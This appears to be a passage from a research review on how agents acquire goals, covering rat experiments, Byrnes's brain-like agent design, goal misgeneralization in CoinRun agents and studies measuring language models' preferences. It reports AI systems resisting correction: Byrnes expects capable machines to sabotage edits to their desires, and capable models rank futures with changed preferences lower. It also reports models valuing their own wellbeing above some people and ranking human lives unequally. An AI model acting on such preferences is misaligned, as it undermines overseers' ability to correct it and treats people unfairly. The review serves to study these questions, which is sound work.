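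The algorithm also changes the agent's preferences, since it returns a new goal with an extra state in the ranking. Amir and colleagues see this as a possible explanation of where goals come from, and suggest that agents with limited resources should favour goals whose states they can reach. In the opening of a chess game, for example, developing the pieces is a more useful goal than checkmate. Adding a state is harmless if it serves only as a step towards the original goal, as the milestones did in Minecraft. But if the agent gave up on checkmate because developing pieces was easier, it would no longer be pursuing what a designer who wanted checkmate intended.

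### Gains, costs and changes of model

Defining states by a goal saves an agent from representing what doesn't matter to it. Someone crossing a road needs to know about the pedestrian signal, and someone hailing a taxi needs to know which cars are free. Amir and colleagues also predict that telic agents will learn faster than reward-trained ones when they get food only after visiting several places in the right order and within set times. They have not tested this, and they assume that the agent already has a detailed representation of its goal, which gives it much of what a reward-trained agent would have to discover.

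An agent whose model keeps only the distinctions relevant to its current goal may have to relearn its environment when the goal changes. Someone who decides she wants coffee can group her routes by whether they pass the café only if she knows which ones do. If her model had kept only "routes to the park", she would have to learn the streets again. The 2025 paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and setting aside how it learns one. Telic states then group that model's predictions, and a new goal requires only a new grouping, provided the model predicts everything the new goal refers to.

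When the goal changes, an active inference agent can keep its predictions and score them against a new p(o). A change of model is harder to handle. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives 0.9 to finding a diamond, and the agent then learns that some diamonds contain carbon-14. It now has to split the 0.9 between two kinds of diamond. If it splits this equally, the risk of always finding an ordinary diamond rises from 0.105 to 0.80, and the agent will want half its diamonds to contain carbon-14. It had no such desire for variety before its model described the same outcomes in finer detail.

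A richer kind of goal might cope better. *On Goal-Models*, a forum post, proposes that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. For example, an architect's idea of a cathedral includes how the parts fit together, though she may have no idea how to score every other possible building. A commenter on the post argues that this structure could help an agent repair its goal after discovering that something the goal depends on does not exist. De Blanc's robot had only four numbers to work with instead, and a preferred distribution by itself also contains only numbers. The post calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and doesn't explain how an agent would learn such a goal or repair it.

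## Old knowledge, new wants: animal experiments and brain-like agent designs

An animal's needs change many times a day, while its surroundings mostly stay the same. A rat that knows where to find water and grain can go to one when thirsty and the other when hungry, but only if it remembers what each place contains, not just how good it was on the last visit. Psychologists have tested whether rats have such memories by changing what a rat needs, or how it feels about a food, and then watching what it does before it can learn anything new. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws on these results to explain how a brain attaches goals to concepts it has learned, and how an artificial agent might do the same.

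### Ten days in a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats run through a maze of T-shaped junctions, where a wrong turn led to a dead end and counted as an error. Some rats found food at the end of the maze every day, and their errors fell steadily. Others never found food and improved only a little. A third group first found food on day 11. The next day, this group made fewer errors than the rats that had found food every day.

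The late-fed rats could hardly have learned the whole route from a single meal, so Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned it while wandering about unrewarded. Psychologists call this latent learning. The leading theory of the time, whose supporters compared the brain to a telephone switchboard (*Goals and Habits in the Brain*, 2013), had trouble explaining it. In that theory, training strengthens connections between what a rat senses and what it does. Without food to strengthen the correct turns, the rats should have learned little of the route before they were fed.

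Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticized the common claims that these experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement and that behavioural theories cannot explain the results. *Tell me why* (2024), a review of research on memory, attributes the behaviour of the never-fed rats to the small reward of getting out of the maze. The late-fed rats also got out every day, so a defender of the older theory could say that escape taught them the route and food gave them a reason to hurry.

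The result also leaves open what the rats had stored. Tolman thought it was something like a map, which a rat could use to work out routes it had never taken. In 1946 he and two colleagues tested this with the sunburst maze. They blocked a familiar roundabout path to food and offered the rats a fan of new paths, and many rats chose one that led roughly towards the food. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of such experiments by Duvelle and Grieves, reports poor replicability and little evidence of shortcuts.

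A rat could manage with less than a map. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, suggest that for each place *s* and action *a*, the animal stores how often it expects to visit every other place *s′* afterwards, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′, a) is this number and R(s′) is the reward at *s′*, the value of the action is

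Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′, a) · R(s′).

The rat can learn M without any food. When it finds some, it only has to change one R, and the values of actions all over the maze change with it.

Suppose a left turn leads to a second junction, where one way leads to box G and the rat has so far gone each way equally often. If each step of delay multiplies a visit by 0.9, M for the left turn and G is 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. A rat that relies on M therefore values the left turn at 0.405 as soon as it finds food worth 1 in G. A planner would value the left turn at 0.81, because it would intend to take the way that leads to G. If a right turn always led to food worth 0.6, also in two steps, the right turn would be worth 0.486, and the rat that relied on M would choose it.

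M therefore depends on how the animal behaved while exploring, and latent learning seems to as well. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, some rats made unrewarded trips that ended at the future food box. They later learned faster than rats that had explored for as long but left the maze from wherever they happened to be, and both groups did better than rats new to the maze. Menezes and colleagues' simulated agents also learned fastest when earlier exploration had ended at the future goal. Old knowledge can serve a new want without planning, though it works less well when the new want calls for different behaviour.

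### A food that has lost its appeal

In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for a food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it yields no food, because a rat that tasted the food could learn from the new experience that pressing now has a bad result. If the rat presses less than other rats that still like the food, it must have combined two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

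Rats do press less after moderate training, but after long training they often keep pressing. The usual explanation is that practice turns the action into a habit. The rat has stored a value for pressing but not which food that value came from, so a change in the food doesn't change the value. Only new experience of pressing can lower it. If the value starts at 1 and each disappointing press removes a tenth of what remains, it is still 0.59 after five presses.

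*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) proposes another explanation, called defocusing. With long practice, the rat's prediction may blur from "fresh watermelon" to "something juicy and pleasant". An illness that turns the rat against watermelon would not affect this vaguer concept, so the rat would keep working for the watermelon. It would still be using a world model, but one too coarse to reflect the change in its preferences, like the merged model of the porch that could not represent the lamp.

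They apply this idea to a study by Holland (2004), in which overtrained rats kept working for a food that had lost its appeal. A signal for that food still made the rats work harder, but it drew them to the food dish less often than before. The loss of appeal had evidently changed one behaviour and not the other, so an observer who measured only one of them would have misjudged what the rats wanted.

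### A lever that meant salt

While devaluation removes an existing attraction, Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, created an attraction to a taste that their rats had only ever found disgusting.

Researchers fitted twelve rats with tubes that led into their mouths. When a metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, the tube delivered water three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes staying pressed against the opposite wall.

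After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state that laboratory rats normally never experience. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again, without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and were soon sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. They tasted the salt water again only after this test, and now mostly reacted to it as they would to something pleasant. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

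The rats had no memory of strong salt being good, so they could not have recalled its new value. Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have remembered that this lever signaled salt, not just that it signaled something unpleasant. A rat that had stored only a value for the lever would have kept avoiding it.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Roughly, the attraction of a cue is

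r + log κ + γV,

where *r* is the value the rat learned earlier, κ represents the present state of its brain and body, and γV is the discounted value of what comes next. When κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its old value. If *r* is −2 and V is 0, any κ above about 7.4 makes the cue attractive. But a κ that applied to every cue would have made the other two levers more attractive as well. It has to apply only to cues for salt, so the equation also needs a memory of what each lever predicts.

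It is debatable whether the rats' preferences changed at all. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models a rat with a drive that measures how far its body is from the ideal state. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and the reward is how much closer the rat gets to it. Taking in 3 units moves a rat at 10 away from the ideal, for a reward of −3, and moves a rat at 4 closer to it, for a reward of 3. Both rats have the same goal, and only their bodies differ. Decision theorists similarly explain why someone wants a cold drink in July but not in January by including the weather in the description of the outcome.

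The experiment is weaker evidence of planning because the rats gained nothing by nibbling a metal lever. Dayan and Berridge mention a simpler mechanism, first suggested by Pavlov, in which the cue activates some of the same brain areas as the taste and so takes on some of the taste's appeal. The animal need not mistake the cue for what it predicts. When a hungry rat learns that another rat's arrival signals food, it greets and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

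In some earlier experiments, rats newly short of sodium did not perform actions that would have obtained salt until they had tasted salt in that state. In others, they pressed a lever they had learned to associate with salt. Robinson and Berridge think the presence of a distinctive cue explains the difference. Rats may therefore re-evaluate a cue in front of them more readily than the remembered result of an action. The researchers acknowledge that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for a metal lever to become attractive. The appetite for salt during a shortage is presumably inherited, so their experiment does not show that a rat could attach an arbitrary new want to old knowledge in the same way.

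### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Genes can build a brain that responds to salt, pain or warmth, but they cannot specify which cells in an adult brain will represent a football match, because the brain has to learn what that is. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes the same difficulty for machines, whose learned world models consist of unlabelled items that refer to one another.

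He thinks the brain handles this with two systems. A learning system, mainly the neocortex, builds the world model from scratch during the animal's life. A largely innate steering system is in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It gets information about hunger or sodium directly from the body and has its own simple processing of sights and sounds, so it doesn't need to interpret the world model.

Learned assessors connect the two. Each assessor takes the animal's current thought and predicts something the steering system can use, such as whether a plan will lead to eating salt or whether it is time to tense up. The steering system combines these predictions into a judgement of how desirable the thought is, and can weight them differently as the body's state changes.

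A minimal version with made-up numbers reproduces the salt result. During training, an assessor learns that the lever predicts salt with a probability of 0.9. The steering system multiplies this by −5 when the rat has enough sodium and by 5 when it has too little. When the rat becomes short of sodium, the lever's appeal therefore rises from −4.5 to 4.5, although the assessor has learned nothing new. The sugar lever has a different assessor, so its appeal doesn't change. Byrnes cites the salt-starved rats as an example of what such an arrangement makes possible.

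### How someone comes to like football

Byrnes points out that a person cannot like football before she has a concept of it. On his account, a girl whose uncle takes her to matches might come to like it as follows.

At first she sees a ball, a pitch and a lot of people shouting. Her learning system gets better at predicting how these go together, and some of its latent variables come to represent football. The concept doesn't appeal to her yet, because no assessor responds to it.

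Then her team scores while she is absorbed in the game, and her uncle hugs her. Her steering system responds to the hug with a positive signal of, say, 10. The assessor for such signals had predicted 0, and learning reduces this error by strengthening the assessor's connections from whatever concepts are active. The concept of football is the most active. If each such moment removes 30 per cent of the error, the prediction rises to 3, then 5.1, then about 6.6.

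On Thursday she thinks about going to Saturday's match. The thought activates the same latent variables, the assessor outputs 6.6, and the plan appeals to her before anything pleasant has happened. She can now plan for football by saving up for a ticket or checking the bus times, though nothing in her genes refers to football. Dreamer's separate reward predictor works in a similar way, but Dreamer has no bodily needs that could change how much each prediction counts.

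As the prediction approaches 10, the error shrinks and learning slows. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and it is one reason he doubts that such an agent would care only about wireheading. The girl may later learn that certain signals in her brain accompany her pleasure. If football already predicts the pleasure, little error remains to make her like the signals themselves. Byrnes expects people and brain-like machines to want reward to some extent, alongside the other things they have come to want.

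The arrangement also lets the agent repair its goals. If the girl's world model changes so much that the old connections no longer fit, her steering system will still respond to hugs and excitement, and the assessor can learn again from those responses. De Blanc's robot had no such signal to correct it. But this repair works only for things that produce a signal. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy receives no signal that depends on the friend, so nothing would restore that hope's connection to the world model if it were lost.

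An agent that understood the process that adjusts its assessors might object to it. Byrnes compares the process to a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires. He would not mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects a capable machine to sabotage the process by default, unless it had come to approve of being corrected.

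### Values as concepts that carry feeling

Sotala (2016) reached a similar view from psychology in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He wanted to define human values for machines that are supposed to learn them, and he thought preference orderings were inadequate because they record what people choose but not why.

His example is land ownership. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes then raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The old rule gives the wrong answer here, but someone who knows why people value owning land can see that a high flight takes away little of what they value.

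Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. The good or bad feeling attached to each concept would then encode at least part of the brain's value function. He cites the salt-deprived rats as evidence that such feelings depend on the state of the body. The feelings also spread from one concept to another, much as a learning program passes value back to the states that lead to a reward. For example, a man who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious whenever somebody might invite him to one.

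People can want things without liking them, as in some compulsions, so feeling may not explain everything that motivates them. Sotala focuses on liking because he thinks the values that matter most to us involve it, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

Another question is where the concepts come from. Sotala points to a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games and, in Space Invaders, came to represent situations of similar value in similar ways, even when they looked different. That program learned its features from the score. Tolman and Honzik's rats apparently learned their way around a maze with little or no reward, so reward probably isn't the only thing that shapes an animal's concepts. Byrnes's design fits this finding better, because its learning system forms concepts to make predictions, and the assessors attach feelings to them afterwards.

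### When the wrong concept gets the credit

An assessor cannot reliably identify which active concept produced a signal. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, then discovered that evening that she was coming down with flu. Laboratory animals make similar mistakes. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) describes overshadowing, in which two cues appear together before an outcome and the more noticeable one gains more control over the animal's responses. Similarly, if the girl's uncle had bought her chips at every match, she might have come to love chips.

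Byrnes calls the rule for assigning credit dumb, but he thinks evolution has limited the damage. Rats easily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before nausea, and to freeze at a sound that came before an electric shock, but they don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. This may be because the assessor for nausea receives its input from areas that process taste. Cells in one of these areas also stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, which is about how long a bad meal takes to make an animal ill. A designer would need to find similar restrictions for each signal she built in, and these would probably be harder to find for kindness than for nausea.

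Desires that form this way can also conflict. The same trip to the gym can be more appealing when the agent thinks of it as "going to the gym to get strong" than as "going to the gym". Byrnes considers some inconsistency inevitable because the assessors respond to how the agent thinks of a plan as well as to its outcome. Such an agent could still notice its inconsistencies and learn to correct them, but it would not automatically meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

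The neuroscience behind this is unsettled. In a separate group of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and a lack of sodium together greatly increased activity in areas linked to dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. The increase was larger than with a lack of sodium alone. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in one of these areas, the nucleus accumbens, did not change rats' appetite for salt. The response to a salt cue might still depend on dopamine even if the appetite does not.

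A machine built to Byrnes's plan would not need dopamine, so this dispute barely weakens the design. His claim that the neocortex learns its world model from scratch matters more. If many of the model's concepts were innate, inherited wants could refer to them directly, and the brain would be much weaker evidence that a designer can attach a goal to a learned model without knowing its concepts in advance.

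## Goals that training produces: CoinRun agents and language models

The designer of a machine like Byrnes's would still choose the innate signals that its wants develop from. Most trained systems have no separate part for such signals. Programmers choose a reward or a collection of texts, but they don't write a utility function. Training then adjusts the network's connections, and any aims the finished system has are stored in the same connections as its skills. Researchers have looked for these aims in small game-playing agents, where they control every detail of the training, and in language models, where they control much less but can ask thousands of questions.

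### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to collect a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge number of them and can't succeed by memorizing a few.

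Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind. The agents had an actor and a critic like Dreamer's, but no world model to plan with. They learned to dodge the obstacles and reach the coin. The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents moved through the levels as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

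Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike that of the delivery robot with the faulty scanner. The coin still earned 10 points, but the agents missed out on them.

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compare how probable an agent's path would be if the agent was heading for some goal and if it was following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, a path that led to the goal's former location was about eight million times as probable if the agent was heading for a goal. The arbitrary rule was the better explanation for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

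An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline that randomly moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding lava and monsters, since it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it.

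### Why the reward could not decide

In every training level, the coin lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, so "get the coin", "get to the end wall" and "keep moving right" all earned the same reward. The goal the network learned therefore depended on which was easiest to learn. Moving right is probably easier than going for the coin, because it calls for much the same action everywhere, whereas going for the coin requires the network to find a small object in the image and steer towards it.

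The same agent can learn two different substitutes for the coin. In CoinRun, the critic learned to value the wall at the end of a level, while the actor learned to move right. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped there. The actor instead went through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

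When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in about half of those levels, it loses only about 1 per cent of its total reward, yet this was enough for training to favour the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere.

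Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in mazes. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agents still collected them all before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

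Later researchers have tried to prevent such failures without listing every possible confusion. The agent in *CoinRun*, called ACE, kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward there, and reportedly generalized to the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that concentrates training on levels where the agent's regret is large. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that runs for the wall has a large regret whenever the coin is somewhere else, so even rare levels like this get attention. But the method can't help if no available level separates the two goals.

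### Goals left over from earlier training

It is hard to predict which feature of a goal an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

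Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object such as a red cross or a black ring. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen.

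Nothing in training required the agents' choices between such pairs to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score(A) − score(B)))).

If A scores one point more than B, and B scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 73 per cent of the time, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

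After training on a second goal, agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to prefer it more, and their preference for the second object's new feature grew much less than it would have without the shared one.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the values of an object's features until they add up to 3, and shape gains twice as much as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 2 and "red" a value of 1. If the next goal is a red ring, "red" already contributes 1, so the total needs to rise by only 2. "Ring" ends up at 1.33 and "red" at 1.67, while "cross" stays at 2. If the first goal had been a blue cross, "red" would have started at 0 and "ring" would have reached 2. Byrnes's "finders keepers" rule works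 the same way, because a feature that already predicts the reward leaves less value for other features to gain.

Brown and Young's own method also simulates how a few such numbers change during training. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training history that they had not used to fit it. They deliberately chose a simple setting, with small networks and objects that differ only in colour and shape. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that might acquire value in a language model.

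### Asking a language model what it prefers

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns through further training to answer as a helpful assistant. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the preferences these models express are consistent enough for a utility function to describe them.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, because a model's answers can vary and can depend on which option comes first.

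To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised in the 1920s. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a spread σ, as if the respondent's feeling about the outcome varied a little each time. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*.

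Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and a coffee mug has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The difference between the means is 0.8 and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79, or about 16 answers out of 20. If a fridge magnet has a mean of −0.6 and a spread of 0.6, the mug beats it with the same probability. The formula then predicts that the kayak will beat the magnet 97 per cent of the time, even if nobody has asked about that pair. If the language model preferred the magnet to the kayak, no choice of means would fit all three answers.

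Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by the accuracy of such predictions. They fitted the means and spreads to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs and tested them on others. For OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of the test pairs. Utilities fitted to random answers were right in 50.3 per cent.

Coherence increased with capability. Across 23 models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of triples contained a preference cycle, which a money pump could exploit, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss decided each pairwise preference.

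Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models treat gambles as expected utility theory requires. If a model's answers give $0 a utility of −0.5 and $100 a utility of 0.3, an even chance of each should have a utility of −0.1. They estimated the gamble's utility separately by asking the model to compare it with other outcomes. This estimate was closer to the expected utility in more capable models, including when the question described an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to judge the probabilities. Agreement was not guaranteed, because the utilities of certain outcomes were fitted to how consistently the model chose between them, not to choices between lotteries as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

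The researchers also found signs that models value some states as means to others. The utility that models assigned to "Bob works hard to get a promotion" tended to fit the chance that he gets one. The fit was much worse when the question gave unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely.

A utility fitted this way depends on the language model's beliefs as well as any preferences it has. Mazeika and colleagues point out that if a model believes cancer has already been cured, it may assign little utility to news of a cure. The questions don't describe the rest of the world, so each model can assume something different about it.

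### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AI systems' wellbeing above that of some people. A model may still answer no when asked directly whether one country's people matter more than another's.

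Nobody asked GPT-4o to make a trade of ten for one. The researchers asked it to compare outcomes that involved different numbers of lives, and fitted a curve for each country *X*,

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X,

where *N* is the number of lives. The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utilities. If *a* is the same for both, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a gap of 1.15 between the two values of *b*, it is about 10 when *a* is 0.5 and about 100 when *a* is 0.25. So a model that responds weakly to the number of lives will appear to make extreme trades, even if its preference between the countries is no stronger. The ratio is a fair summary of the fitted curves but a poor measure of how strongly a model favours one country.

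Mazeika and colleagues also examined how the models ranked futures in which the models' own preferences had changed. The more capable models ranked these futures lower when the change reversed a stronger preference. The researchers say this does not show that present models resist such changes. The larger models also tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

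Newer models produce similar rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with separate sets of questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model on every set. The average is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 92.0 per cent, because each set contained only one kind of outcome. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, most of the rankings were sensible, such as placing human lives above animal lives. But the models also ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

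### Answers that depend on the question

When a model finds two outcomes about equally good, it often answers with the same letter whichever order they are listed in. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as the model's way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50 per cent preference for each outcome.

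They have some evidence for this reading. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it had a consistent preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over the orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models. GPT-4o's average preference was 90.3 per cent in one direction, so at most about a fifth of the pairs can have depended entirely on order.

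Adding an option to answer "indifferent" can change the result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reran part of the study with this option and did not reproduce its high-level findings about how a model ranks lives. In a separate test, they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries.

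The version of *Utility Engineering* that appeared at NeurIPS in late 2025 includes many checks on wording. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, and when the researchers added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options or asked the questions in the middle of a long programming task. These checks suggest that the rankings aren't an accident of one prompt, but they all kept the choice between two options, so they don't resolve Khan and colleagues' main objection. Still, a neutral answer doesn't prove that a model is indifferent. Its developers may have trained it to avoid comparing the worth of different people, and a forced choice may reveal a leaning it wouldn't otherwise express.

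Even with forced choices, a single ranking may be too simple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. Two of its four sets of questions are about jokes and moral dilemmas. The other two are factual, asking which of two cities has more people and which of two atoms has the longer half-life. A model that knows geography will rank cities consistently, but that wouldn't show that it wants cities to be large. Consistent answers to "which is better?" could likewise reflect a stable judgement about what is good, without any desire to bring it about.

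Numerical answers seem less consistent than rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for a mug and $50 for a lamp, she should be indifferent between the lamp and the mug plus $20. The models' answers broke rules of this kind, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize them. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, though, so their answers bear only indirectly on the rankings in *Utility Engineering*.

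Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested models' preferences about money in games where a player decides how to share a sum. Most models favoured equal splits, and their aversion to inequality was stronger than people's in similar experiments. When the researchers removed the social setting from the description, the models shifted towards the larger payoff. A person might do the same, since sharing with someone differs from solving an arithmetic problem. But a utility function fitted to choices under one description would mispredict choices under the other.

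### From choosing to acting

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, rather than only offering pairs of options. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers are still statements about what the model would do. Economists have long distinguished the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models.

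In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities, then gave the models other tasks without telling them to act on their preferences. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, each model's advice correlated with its earlier ranking at 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All five models also refused more often to give donation advice when the question involved entities they ranked low.

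The preferences had much less influence on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would win money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better when the money would go to an entity they ranked high, one did slightly worse, and the other two showed no clear pattern. On longer agentic tasks, no model did significantly better for the entities it preferred.

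Zhou and Ackerman looked for such an effect in open-ended writing, where a model can vary its effort more. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as part of an imaginary competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome near the top of its ranking and once for an outcome near the bottom. Other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, then judged which piece was better.

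| What the researchers compared | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others rule out some simple explanations for it. The models could write better, since an appeal for effort usually made them do so, and the judges could tell the difference. The models didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund either, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this result may reflect that training rather than the models' rankings.

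An agent that maximized expected utility would write better for a cause it preferred, provided it thought quality mattered and extra effort had little downside. The result is therefore strong evidence that these rankings do not work as incentives in tasks like this. Donation advice may be different because being asked for it is almost the same as being asked the original survey question.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests the connection in games with payoffs for the model, a partner and the environment. The researchers fitted preferences to a model's answers and used them to predict its play in the last round. That round has no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions differed most consistently from the model's actual play in how much money it took for itself.

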